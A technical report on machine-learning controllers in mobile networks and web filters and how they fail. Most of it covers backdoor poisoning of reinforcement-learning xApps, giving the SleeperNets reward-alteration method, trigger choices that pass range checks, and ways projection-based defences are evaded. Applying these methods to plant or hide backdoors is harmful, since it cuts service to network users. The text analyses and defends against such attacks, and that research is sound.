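# Poisoned, Compromised and Erroneous Machine-Learning Models in Network Control

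## How machine-learning models control networks and how they fail

Mobile operators, internet carriers and web-hosting companies use machine-learning models for decisions that engineers or fixed rules once made, such as which base station should serve a phone or whether a web request comes from a person or an attacker's script. Such a model works inside a control loop, in which a system repeatedly measures the network, chooses an action and applies it. Someone may have corrupted the model's training data, altered the finished model or fed it false measurements, or the model may simply be wrong. Whatever the cause, the network equipment carries out the instruction, and users notice only that a call has dropped or a page won't load.

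### A cell that moves users to its neighbour

A cell is the area that one base-station antenna covers. A phone near the border of two cells measures the signal from both and reports the readings to the network. Under the ordinary rule, the network moves the phone from cell A to cell B (a handover) once B's signal has exceeded A's by a set margin for a set time. The rule doesn't account for crowding, so a phone may stay in a crowded cell A while B has spare capacity.

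To correct for that, operators use a cell individual offset, a number of decibels that the network adds to a cell's measured signal before the comparison. Suppose the phone receives A at −95 dBm and B at −97 dBm (nearer zero is stronger), and the margin is 3 dB. The phone stays with A. With an offset of 6 dB, B counts as −91 dBm, which is 4 dB stronger than A, so the phone moves to B even though the signals it receives haven't changed.

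Eskandarpour and Soleimani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoS Aware Load Balancing*, used a learned controller to choose the offsets. At each interval, the controller receives figures for load, signal quality, delay, packet loss, throughput and recent handovers, then raises or lowers the offsets slightly. They capped each step because abrupt changes can send phones back and forth between the same two cells, a fault known as ping-pong handover. In a Python simulation, the controller achieved higher throughput and fairness than fixed handover rules, with less delay and fewer needless handovers.

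The measurements at one moment are the state s. The controller uses a policy π, a function from states to actions, to choose an action a = π(s). The network then moves to a next state s′, which depends on s, a, and things that no controller sets, such as people boarding a train or starting a video.

Reinforcement learning is a common way to find π when nobody can write it down. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward r after each one, and adjusts π to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lacava, Polese and colleagues (2022), in *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks*, used the reward

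r = β(log R′ − log R) − k

for each user. R and R′ are the user's throughput before and after the action, β is the user's weight, and k is a charge for making a handover, highest just after the previous handover and shrinking exponentially with time. The logarithm makes doubling a slow connection worth as much as doubling a fast one. Trained on more than 40 million data points, the controller raised throughput and spectral efficiency by about 50% on average over traditional handover rules, for up to 126 simulated users and eight simulated base stations. Nothing outside s and r bears on what such a controller does. If the throughput counter is wrong, the controller learns from the wrong number.

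### Where models act, and how fast

The controller that Lacava and colleagues built runs on O-RAN, an open architecture for mobile radio networks in which parts and control software can come from different vendors. Its control applications run on a platform called the radio access network (RAN) intelligent controller, or RIC. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these applications by speed. An rApp works on timescales longer than a second, with a view of the whole network and its history, and might decide which cells to switch off overnight. An xApp acts on fresh measurements within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A typical xApp job is steering phones between cells. Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run alongside the base station's own software and act in under 10 milliseconds.

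An engineer can read an rApp's plan for the night, but an xApp makes decisions too quickly for anyone to read them in real time. Any check on an xApp's decisions as it makes them therefore has to be done by software.

Outside the radio network, models also help route and filter traffic. Traditional routers work out paths by exchanging messages, whereas in software-defined networking (SDN) a central program, the SDN controller, computes routes for a whole network and installs them in the equipment. A model can forecast traffic demand for the controller or choose how to split traffic between links, typically over seconds or minutes. A bad choice may overload a link that thousands of unrelated users share. In a traffic filter, a model scores a single request or connection, and the filter allows, challenges or blocks it within milliseconds, so a wrong score can make a user's page fail almost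 immediately.

An operations agent is a language model with tools that diagnoses faults and proposes or makes changes to running systems. These agents are slower and have a wider reach. Mayhoub and colleagues describe one, MobiLLM, that plans responses to security threats and needs human approval to carry them out. Another, AgentRAN, turns an operator's written instructions into coordinated actions by rApps, xApps and dApps. The Finnish operator Elisa plans to use agents for diagnosis and action across its network, according to TelecomTV's *Elisa and Google Cloud expand collaboration to deliver AI-driven autonomous networks*.

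### Four ways the loop goes wrong

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, so that training itself produces a bad π. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives a crude example, in which a phone reports low throughput while getting high throughput. An application that learns from such reports will make worse decisions for everyone. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when given a particular input, called the trigger. For example, an xApp that divides capacity between slices (shares of a mobile network reserved for one kind of service or customer) might be fair in every test and then deprive some users of capacity when the trigger is present.

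Tampering changes π after training, by editing or replacing the model file or the application around it. It too can install a backdoor. Because tampering leaves the training data alone, inspecting that data would not reveal it, and neither would tests that engineers ran before the change. Comparing the running software with a trusted copy can reveal it, and Mayhoub and colleagues report a proposal to do this continuously for xApps and rApps.

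In input manipulation, also called evasion, an attacker causes a sound model to receive a false state s̃, and the controller correctly computes π(s̃). Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, describe a model that predicts the quality each phone would get in each cell. An attacker who manipulates its inputs so that it rates one cell best for every phone can send all users to that cell at once.

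Models can fail without an attacker. They may face conditions unlike anything in their training data. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, this happens readily in networks partly because operators try only a narrow range of settings on live equipment, for fear of degrading service, so their records contain little about other settings. The records also contain few examples of rare events such as sudden spikes in delay. The data may be noisy or out of date, or two vendors may define the same counter differently. Failures can also come from the code around a model, as in the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025, when an oversized input file for a bot-detection model crashed the software that delivers web pages.

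| Failure | Place on the loop | Who could cause it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The data behind π | Data or model suppliers; application developers; owners of phones whose reports the operator stores | Write access to the training data, or merely the ability to send reports that end up in it |
| Tampering | π itself | Model suppliers; developers of applications or of the platform; providers of containers or hardware | Write access to the stored model or to the machine that runs it |
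| Input manipulation | s | Phone users; anyone on an unprotected link; a malicious application on the same platform | Control of some measurements; no access to the model |
| Plain error | Anywhere | Engineers and suppliers by mistake, or a change in traffic | None |

Of the possible attackers that Habler and colleagues list, an ordinary phone has the least access, but it can still carry out some attacks. It can change its own reports and see the model's decisions that affect it. Suppliers of hardware and container software (the layer that keeps applications apart on shared machines) have the most access, since they could alter any application that runs on their products. Habler and colleagues don't assume that these suppliers are hostile. An outsider may have broken into the supplier first, as in the SolarWinds attack.

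An operator who sees only the output often cannot tell these causes apart. A neighbouring cell may wrongly appear empty because someone forged a report or because a counter stopped updating, and the resulting handovers would be identical.

### From a bad output to a dropped call

Suppose the controller gives cell B an offset of 15 dB, which is far too much. The value first passes through the xApp's own code, where a range limit could reject or reduce it. This is the simplest check, but it catches only gross mistakes. An offset of 5 dB would pass even if the right value was 1 dB, and a poisoned or misled model may well produce such ordinary-looking values.

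The xApp passes its decision to the RIC, which could compare the decision with the xApp's usual behaviour and hold it back if it differs greatly. Groen and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring. With a slower application, there is time to test the change on a simulated copy of the network or ask an engineer.

The RIC sends the instruction to the base station over a link called E2. Without protection, an attacker on that link could forge instructions in one direction or measurements in the other. Encryption and authentication stop both and add very little delay. Groen and colleagues measured at most 50 microseconds of extra processing per packet on their test platform, though this processing used a good deal of processor capacity. These protections don't stop bad decisions from a genuine xApp, because those are properly signed and arrive intact.

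The base station then applies the offset. It can enforce its own limits, and a full target cell can reject the handover. If neither happens, a phone that receives A at −95 dBm and B at −106 dBm now counts B as −91 dBm, and the network switches the phone to B. Its new signal is 11 dB weaker than the old one, a factor of about twelve in power, and if both cells use the same frequency, A's transmissions now interfere with it.

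The connection to B soon fails, which is called a radio link failure, and the phone searches for a cell to reconnect to. If it reconnects to A, *Self-Organization in Disaster Resilient Heterogeneous Small Cell Networks* (2015) calls this an "early handover". The user hears a gap in the call. If no cell accepts the phone in time, the call drops.

If the offset is too low, the phone instead stays connected to A as the signal fades, and the link breaks before or during the move. The network often can't prevent this. *Self-Organizing Mobility Robustness Optimization in LTE Networks with eICIC* (2013) reports from field experience with 4G networks that most handover failures for users in vehicles occurred because the phone could not decode the message giving it permission to send its measurement report. The network therefore never received the report that would have prompted the handover.

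The rate of dropped calls depends on how often phones move between cells as well as on how often a handover fails. If each handover has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in ten handovers is nearly 10%. Ping-pong, in which a phone switches back and forth between cells, can therefore cause dropped calls even when each handover is unlikely to fail.

A web page can fail to load even when the handover succeeds. If cell B has a good signal but is full, the phone connects normally, but its packets wait in a queue until the browser times out. An operator who monitored only failed handovers would miss this problem.

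The last check is software that monitors the network's key performance indicators (KPIs), which are reported measurements such as throughput and error rate, and restores the last known good configuration when they worsen. This happens only after the harm has begun, and the number of people who have lost calls by then depends on how widely the change went out. A staged rollout starts with a small share of the network and expands only while the measurements stay healthy, so the change might affect only the users of a few cells.

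### Why errors feed back

A network controller's action changes the state of the network, which is the controller's next input. One wrong action can therefore affect later decisions, whereas a model that labels photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next.

Delay alone can turn this into a fault. Suppose cell B is 30% full and the controller raises B's offset to attract phones. If the next load figure is old, it still shows 30%, so the controller raises the offset again. When the true figure arrives, B is 95% full, and the controller pushes phones away just as strongly. When a measurement is missing, the platform that Lacava and colleagues built uses one from up to a few hundred milliseconds earlier, which is reasonable if little has changed since.

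Failures can also make a network's performance measurements look better. When a cell drops calls, its load falls, and its average throughput covers only the phones still connected. A controller that received only load and average throughput would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The slower feedback happens through training. O-RAN specifications require developers to train a model offline before it controls anything, which is sensible because, as Lacava and colleagues note, a poorly trained controller could cut off users on a commercial network. But offline training uses records, and those from a live network show what happened under the policy running at the time. If a bad policy kept phones out of cell B for a month, that month's data contain almost nothing about how B performs. An attacker's false inputs enter the same records, so input manipulation one week can become data poisoning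 the next. Automatic retraining speeds up this feedback. In experiments that Mayhoub and colleagues survey, AgentRAN retrained an interference-prediction xApp on its own when network conditions changed.

### How far operators have automated by late 2026

TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, grades networks from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 2, the control loop runs by itself for specific equipment, under rules engineers set in advance. Level 3 systems adjust to changing conditions in some parts of the network, and Level 4 systems add prediction and AI models across more complicated combinations of parts.

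Survey results differ on how autonomous operators' networks are. In 2025 IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a joint study with TM Forum, found an average level of 1.9, with 6% of operators at Level 4. TM Forum's report of March 2026 placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, and 21% of its respondents rated their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. In NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations rated themselves at Levels 1 to 3. An Accenture study that Fierce Network also cites found 79% at Level 0 or 1. The results differ partly because companies grade themselves, and TM Forum has conceded that its evaluation tool is too subjective. Even if the higher figures are right, much of this automation follows fixed rules and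 uses no learned model.

Some network automation is substantial. T-Mobile's autonomous network in the United States made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a severe winter storm in January 2026, the company's chief technology officer said. Nearly a third of the operators in a TM Forum survey had introduced generative AI into network operations.

The main argument for more automation is that people make mistakes too. TM Forum's survey *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* attributes the overwhelming majority of network outages to human error during changes. It gives no figure, and TM Forum promotes automation, but the claim concerns the work that automation would take over. The survey is also relevant to the risk, because 61% of respondents called data quality a very challenging obstacle, a higher share than for any other data problem.

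Elisa has the longest record. A company vice-president told a conference panel, according to the trade publication TelcoTitans, that its incidents had fallen by 83% over fifteen years while data volumes grew more than twenty-fold and operating and capital spending stayed flat. *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%* (Tomás, 2026) reported the same fall, rounded, in July 2026. Earlier accounts are consistent with a long decline. Nokia's *The game changer* reports 73% fewer customer-affecting incidents after a decade of automated operations, with 51,000 automated tasks a day.

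All of these figures come from Elisa itself, with no comparison network, and the company also replaced much of its equipment over the fifteen years. Learned models do not account for all of the improvement. Elisa's vice-president described the early automation, which consisted of separate fixes for separate problems, as a "spaghetti of automations". The company later rebuilt it around a shared data platform and a digital model of the network. That model estimates how each change will affect customers before the change reaches live equipment, and this checking probably accounts for some of the improvement.

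Customers seem to have noticed less improvement than the headline suggests. An earlier report in RCR Wireless News gave a 71% fall in incidents but a 15% fall in complaints. Counting incidents also gives a fault in one cell the same weight as a national outage, so the count would still fall if automation prevented hundreds of small mistakes but caused one very large one.

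## A backdoored model that divides radio capacity between services

An operator that runs several services over the same antennas has to keep deciding how much radio capacity each one gets. In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) trained xApps to make this decision, planted backdoors in them and ran one on an emulated mobile network. When the trigger appeared, the xApp cut one service's slice from about 30 blocks of capacity to 3, and the phone using that slice lost 87% of its throughput. They call their test software MalO-RAN.

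### How a poisoned xApp could reach an operator

Training a reinforcement-learning controller takes more computing power than many operators have. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing market in pretrained controllers, which operators can get from outside vendors or public collections.

*Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) follows an O-RAN application from the supplier's build machines through signing, publication, installation, running and updating. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages, for instance by taking over a build server, stealing the supplier's signing key or replacing a published version with another under the same label. A tampered update could also reach an xApp that an operator has used safely for months. The analysis is conceptual and includes no measurements or cases from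 a working network.

A valid signature confirms who released a package and that nobody has changed it since. It does not reveal a backdoor that was in the model before the supplier signed the package, whether the supplier poisoned the model or trained it on a machine that an attacker controlled. Gajjar et al. (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, warn that malicious logic can get through even when operators check signatures and lists of software components. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) describes a proposal to send each xApp through a publicly trusted body before installation, and notes that the proposal leaves parts of the procurement process uncovered.

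Reading the program's code would not help much either, because the backdoor in MalO-RAN is in the model's weights, the thousands of numbers that determine how a neural network turns measurements into a decision. An engineer cannot tell what the network will do by reading them.

### Fifty blocks and three slices

The emulated base station divides its 10 MHz channel into 50 blocks, which three slices share. One carries broadband traffic at a steady 4 megabits per second. The other two carry small, irregular messages, at 30 kilobits per second for simple machines and 10 kilobits per second for services that need very short delays.

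The xApp contains a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. It receives KPIs such as throughput, queue length and signal quality, and chooses one of 21 ways to divide the blocks. A slice can get as few as 3 blocks or as many as 42. The reward at each step is

r = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + p₃/q₃

where qᵢ is the number of blocks that slice i needs for its traffic and pᵢ is the number it gets. Suppose the slices need 30, 9 and 6 blocks. If each gets what it needs, the reward is 3. If the broadband slice gets only 3 blocks and the others still get what they need, the reward is 0.1 + 1 + 1 = 2.1. Normal training therefore steers the agent away from starving the broadband slice.

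The agent learned offline, as O-RAN specifications require. Its training data came from earlier experiments on Colosseum, an emulator in which real radios transmit to each other through simulated signal conditions. The data cover 73 hours, seven base stations and 42 phones, and contain more than 35 million observations.

### How altered rewards plant a backdoor

The attacker in MalO-RAN wants the xApp to give the broadband slice 3 blocks, the fewest it can get, whenever the trigger is present. This slice has the highest demand, so a shortage would harm its users most. They might be a competitor's customers, for example.

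To plant the backdoor, the attacker alters a small share of the observations during training. In each of these, the attacker sets a few KPIs to the trigger values and replaces the usual reward, which depends on how well the slices' needs are met, with a high reward for the harmful allocation and a low one for any other. The agent therefore learns to choose the harmful allocation when the trigger appears. The other observations keep their true rewards, so the agent also learns to divide the blocks sensibly the rest of the time.

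Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, were the first to plant backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents this way. They fixed the altered rewards at +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other. They tested the method on agents that played six Atari games, with a small patch on the screen as the trigger. When the attacker wanted one particular action, altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to plant the backdoor. The agents played as well as normal ones until the patch appeared, and then played badly.

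Fixed rewards have a weakness, which comes from the agent's interest in later rewards as well as the next one. An agent compares actions by r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the total reward it can expect from the next state onwards. Take γ = 0.9 and a fixed reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Suppose that starving the broadband slice leaves a long queue, from which the agent can expect a future total of 18, while a sensible allocation leads to a future total of 20. Then

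- the harmful allocation is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.7;
- the sensible allocation is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 17.5.

The agent makes the sensible choice despite the trigger, and the attack fails.

In this example, a fixed reward of ±1 would be just large enough to reverse the result. But Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that no fixed size c works in every environment. In one environment they constructed, refusing the attacker's action incurs a penalty of c once but leads to a state that gives a reward of c at every later step. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth about 9c in total, so refusing is the better choice however large c is.

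They also showed that fixed rewards can spoil the agent's normal behaviour. In a second environment, the agent can reach its goal by a short path or by a long one, where it meets more triggers. It earns a bonus at each trigger, so it may learn to take the long path. A buyer might notice the poor performance and reject the agent before the attacker could use the backdoor.

SleeperNets, their own attack, adapts the reward to the situation. In a triggered state the agent receives

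r = 1 − γV(s′) for the attacker's action, and r = 0 − γV(s′) for any other.

When the agent adds γV(s′) to compare the actions, the future terms cancel, so the harmful allocation is worth exactly 1 and every other allocation 0. In the example above, the harmful choice is worth 1 − 16.2 + 16.2 = 1 and the sensible one 0 − 18 + 18 = 0, so the long queue no longer affects the choice. A similar correction to the reward just before each trigger keeps the value of normal states unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by seeking triggers out.

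The attacker doesn't know V in advance. SleeperNets therefore waits until the agent has finished a run, estimates V from the rewards that followed each state, and alters the record before the agent learns from it. Both SleeperNets and the fixed-reward attack require access to the machine on which the agent trains. Rathbun and colleagues compared the two in six simulated tasks, including driving, robot navigation and trading. SleeperNets made the agents choose the attacker's action 100% of the time in all six. The version of TrojDRL they tested, which could not dictate the agent's actions during training, had success rates from 57% to nearly 100%.

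### Success at different shares of poisoned data

Lacava and colleagues tried both attacks on the slicing agent. The attack success rate in the table is how often the agent chose the harmful allocation when the trigger was present. Where there are two figures, each comes from a different set of trigger KPIs.

| Share of training observations altered | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
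| 1% | 90.4% and 91.2% | 0.5% and 0.3% |
| 10% | 91.6% and 90.7% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1.2% and 1.5% | 0.4% and 0.3% |

An agent that picked at random among 21 allocations would choose the harmful one 4.8% of the time. TrojDRL's agents chose it less often, which suggests that they had learned to avoid it and that the trigger did not change this. Lacava and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed rewards, which cannot adapt from one recorded state to another. That fits the theory, but they also changed rewards by at most 0.5, when satisfying all three slices is worth about 3. TrojDRL's average change was generally smaller than SleeperNets'. Larger fixed rewards might have worked better.

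SleeperNets also needed more poisoned data here than in most of its original tasks, where between 0.005% and 0.5% was enough. Lacava and colleagues think having more actions to choose from makes the agent harder to corrupt. The attack was nearly useless at 0.5% and about 90% reliable at 1%, but they tested no values in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

One set of trigger KPIs had impossible values, which a simple range check would reject, while the other had values within the normal range. Both sets worked equally well, so an attacker could pass a range check without making the backdoor less effective. The values in the second set never occurred in the original data, so a check for values that the network had never reported before could have flagged them, though on a real network it would also flag many harmless new values.

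Lacava and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the odd collapse at 25%. The trigger KPIs may have appeared so often with mismatched rewards that the model learned to ignore those KPIs. Alternatively, the altered rewards may have dominated early training, so that the agent settled on the harmful allocation in every state, with or without the trigger. In that case, the attack software would have stopped intervening, and no operator would install the resulting model because it would perform badly from the start.

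The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the table. Rathbun and colleagues measured success by adding the trigger to observations and checking what the agent chose. An agent that always chose the harmful allocation would score close to 100% by that measure, but these agents scored about 1%. The explanation can only be right if MalO-RAN measures success differently. Under either explanation, an operator has little protection, since an attacker who trains the model can measure the success rate before release and use 1% or 10% instead.

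### What happened on the emulated network

For the deployed test, Lacava and colleagues installed a SleeperNets xApp on a working RIC connected to a base station on Colosseum. They had poisoned 10% of its training observations with the plausible trigger. One phone, in the broadband slice, downloaded data continuously.

For about 21 seconds the xApp behaved normally and gave the slice around 30 blocks. When the trigger began, the allocation fell to 3 blocks and the phone's throughput dropped by 87% on average. The xApp occasionally gave the slice more blocks for a brief period, because about one in eleven triggered inputs failed to produce the harmful choice.

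The queue of data waiting for the phone shrank by half at the same time, because the download used TCP, the standard protocol for web traffic, which slows the sender down when data gets through slowly. An operator who watched only queue lengths would have thought service had improved. A range limit on the xApp's output wouldn't have helped either, because 3 blocks is one of its normal allocations. A rule outside the model, such as one that always leaves a busy slice at least half of the blocks it needs, would have limited the damage whatever the cause, but the test didn't include one.

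To activate the backdoor, the attacker also has to get the trigger into the xApp's input. They can alter KPIs on an unprotected E2 link from the base station or write false values into the database that applications on the RIC share. A second malicious xApp could write those values from inside the platform, and protecting the E2 link would not prevent it. An attacker with this access can also mislead a sound model, but a backdoor lets them choose the resulting action in advance.

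The test shows that altered training can lead to a slow download, but it gives little idea of how much harm a real attack would do. The emulated network had a single phone, and the other two slices had no users who could have gained from the freed capacity, so the test didn't show the xApp favouring one customer over another. Lacava and colleagues also studied only what they call a strong attacker, who trains the model and has full access to it, as a dishonest vendor would. They left the weaker attacker, who can tamper with the data but not the model, for later work, and consider that case unlikely in O-RAN because models there learn mostly offline.

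### Removing a trigger by projection

An operator who suspects a purchased xApp may be unable to retrain or inspect it. Uddin and colleagues designed ORAN-DEFEND for this situation. It filters the measurements before they reach the xApp and does not change the xApp itself.

The method relies on correlations between KPIs. When a phone's signal improves, its throughput usually rises and its error rate falls, so some combinations of values almost never occur. ORAN-DEFEND records the KPIs while the xApp runs in a trusted setting and finds the directions in which they normally vary. It then replaces each new set of measurements with the nearest point along those directions, a step called projection.

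An example with two measurements shows how this works. Let x be throughput and y signal quality, both scaled so that 0 is the average. Suppose that in clean operation they always rise and fall together, so every reading lies on the line x = y. Projection then replaces (x, y) with the point on the line where both values equal (x + y)/2. A clean reading of (2, 2) stays the same. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds each of three triggers to that reading.

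| Trigger added | Reading received | After projection | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 1.41 |
| (−3, −3) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1.41 |

The trigger (1, −1) is at right angles to the line, so projection removes it completely and restores the true reading of (2, 2). The trigger (−3, −3) runs along the line, so projection leaves it in place, and the resulting reading of (−1, −1) looks exactly like one from a phone with a poor signal. With the trigger (−3, −1), projection removes only the part at right angles to the line, so the xApp receives (0, 0) instead of (2, 2).

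The distance moved also serves as an alarm. In the example, it would catch the first and third triggers but not the second. Uddin and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of clean readings fall below it. One in every hundred clean readings therefore raises a false alarm, or about one every ten seconds for an xApp that makes ten decisions a second. An operator could not have an engineer investigate each one.

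In the real system, each input consists of eight KPIs at 20 successive moments, which makes 160 numbers. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition ranks the directions by how much the clean data vary along them. ORAN-DEFEND keeps the top 20 and discards the other 140. If U is the matrix whose columns are the 20 directions and μ is the average clean input, the filtered version of an input s is

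ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ).

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, adapted from earlier work on Atari games. If the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, the reward lost compared with the best clean controller is at most

L/(1 − γ)² × √(variance in the discarded directions) + an estimation error,

where L measures how sharply the controller's output can change with its input. In practice this is a weak promise. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes 1/(1 − γ)² equal to 10,000. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. Unless L times the square root is below 0.01, the formula permits a loss larger than any that could occur.

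### Where the 100% recovery came from

Uddin and colleagues tested ORAN-DEFEND on a set of Colosseum recordings against SleeperNets, TrojDRL, BadRL and Q-Incept. BadRL alters training only at the moments when the agent's choice matters most, and Q-Incept inserts invented experiences into the agent's stored memory. Recovery, the share of the lost reward that the defence restored, was 100% for all four attacks.

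In these tests, however, the triggers lay entirely outside the clean directions. The experimenters took a change that made the KPIs look worse, removed the part that lay along the clean directions, and used the rest as the trigger. Projection deletes exactly the part they kept, so full recovery was almost guaranteed mathematically. The experiment does show that a small clean sample is enough to find the clean directions. But a real attacker who knew of the defence would have no reason to choose a trigger that projection removes.

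They then repeated the test with the whole change as the trigger. The table compares projection with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns from clean data to rebuild normal inputs. An autoencoder can capture both straight and curved patterns.

| Attack | Part of the trigger outside the clean directions | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
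| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage in the second column is the length of the part of the trigger outside the clean directions, divided by the length of the whole trigger. For the trigger (−3, −1) in the two-dimensional example, this is 1.41/3.16, or 45%. Although two-thirds of the SleeperNets trigger was outside the clean directions, projection restored less than a quarter of the lost reward. It may have restored even less, because the share restored is 7.5% in another comparison in the same paper.

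The alarm also failed for the three attacks that projection did not stop, telling triggered inputs from clean ones little better than chance. For TrojDRL, triggered inputs tended to lie closer to the clean directions than clean inputs did, so they looked more normal. A separate neural network told triggered and clean inputs apart perfectly, but it had learned from labelled examples of both, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger does not have.

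The clean sample must also contain no triggers. When 10% of the sample contained triggers of this second kind, recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the calculation treated the trigger's direction as a normal one. An operator who calibrated the filter on live data during an attack could therefore produce a filter that lets the trigger through.

The test agent makes all of these results, including the autoencoder's, look better because it had only two actions, one normal and one harmful, and the normal one was always right. A filter that removed all useful information would still have scored 100%, provided that the agent then chose the normal action. MalO-RAN's agent had to choose among 21 allocations as demand changed, so a filter that removed detail about demand could cause bad allocations even without an attack. Nobody has shown that such an agent would still work well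 with ORAN-DEFEND. The test also replayed recorded data, with no live RIC.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) had already found the weakness in projection. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, they used the Atari game Breakout to test the method on which ORAN-DEFEND builds. Projection removed a trigger that never appears in normal play, a white square in the corner of the screen. It failed to remove a trigger that looked like a missing brick, because missing bricks are an ordinary part of the game.

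### Defences that look elsewhere

Vyas and colleagues suggested monitoring the model's internal activity instead of its input. In a simple navigation game, the agent's artificial neurons behaved differently when a trigger was in view, even one that blended into the scene. A classifier trained only on clean runs detected up to 92% of the runs that contained triggers, with 3% false alarms. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor selling a sealed product may refuse.

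*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) needs no such access. It runs the suspect model in a simulator and searches for sequences of inputs that make the model perform badly. It tries many inputs and explores further from those that reduce the reward most, much as a chess program explores promising moves. It can therefore find triggers that unfold over many steps, which, according to the paper, projection methods don't address. In a simulated O-RAN network, it raised the detection rate for well-hidden triggers by more than 61 percentage points.

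The same search could also find inputs on which a model with no backdoor fails, since it looks for poor performance whatever the cause. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss a rare trigger. An operator also needs a simulator accurate enough that a failure in simulation is evidence of one on the real network.

Once the search has found a trigger, the program can also guard against it while the model is running. If the program detects the start of the trigger, it simulates several alternative actions and replaces the model's choice with the best one. In a simulated contest between two humanoid robots, this raised a backdoored agent's win rate from 35% to 53%. For an xApp, these simulations would have to finish within its decision time, which may be as short as 10 milliseconds.

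### The energy cost of defence

These defences need very different amounts of computing. Projection in ORAN-DEFEND takes about 6,400 multiplications per decision, roughly a fifth of what the small neural network it protects performs. It takes so few because the input has only 160 numbers. On Atari screens, which have tens of thousands, the calculation took Vyas and colleagues several days, longer than training the agent. Searching for triggers in a simulator requires running the model and a simulated network repeatedly.

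*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the electricity used by a different defence, Deep Partition Aggregation. This defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each poisoned example can therefore corrupt only one model. Training with 500 parts used over 200 watt-hours more than training with 15, an increase of more than 10%. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, because the computer processes poisoned examples in the same way as any others.

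These figures are a poor guide to how much energy the defense would use in an operator's network. The experiment used a standard laboratory task, sorting small photographs into ten categories, and didn't compare energy use with that of an undefended model. With 500 parts, the setting that used more energy, each model had so little data that accuracy fell to about 50%, compared with more than 80% with 15 parts. Even with 15 parts, the attack caused 28% of the targeted images to be misclassified when 40% of the data were poisoned.

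Only the party training the model can use Deep Partition Aggregation, so it offers no protection against a dishonest vendor. An operator that trained its own xApp this way would have to repeat the training work each time it updated the model, and run every model in the vote for each decision. Losada and colleagues also point out that a defence may have a recognisable pattern of power use, which an attacker could use to identify the defence and switch to an attack that it doesn't cover.

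## Traffic filters poisoned by the traffic they learn from

A web application firewall checks each request to a website before the site's own software receives it. Some firewalls keep learning from incoming traffic because websites change and attackers invent new requests. Anyone who can visit the site can then add to the training data. Poisoning a firewall this way only requires sending requests, unlike planting a backdoor in an xApp, where the supplier controls the machine that trains it. Filters can also fail without an attacker, as Cloudflare's bot filter did in November 2025.

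### How a firewall learns what to permit

Many firewalls block any request that matches a signature, which is a pattern taken from a known attack. Attackers get around them by rewording the attack. An allowlist instead describes normal requests and blocks everything else. *WAPP* (2026), from the Cairo security company Cyshield and Coventry University's branch in Egypt, presents a system that learns an allowlist from live traffic. The paper also measures what happens when some of that traffic is malicious.

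The system groups requests by page. For each field, it works out the type and range of values, whether the field is required, and which punctuation marks may appear. A page-number field might accept only digits, and a search box only letters, digits and spaces. Punctuation matters because many attacks insert characters that the website's software treats as code.

Rules like these catch attacks that signatures miss. The researchers sent eleven reworded attacks to a firewall running the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of signatures, at its recommended setting, and five got through. They then sent those five to both a search box and a page-number field protected by learned rules. The rules blocked all ten requests and admitted two ordinary ones.

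Attacks that signatures miss also poison the training data. The learner can ignore requests that the firewall has already blocked, but a missed attack looks like a successful visit. The learner records the attack's punctuation as normal for that field, and the next version of the list permits it.

### Two bad requests in a thousand

*WAPP* tested how many malicious requests this takes, using the username field of a deliberately vulnerable practice website. The researchers switched off all trust filtering and gave the learner 990 ordinary requests and a varying number of malicious ones. They then tested the finished list with ten attacks.

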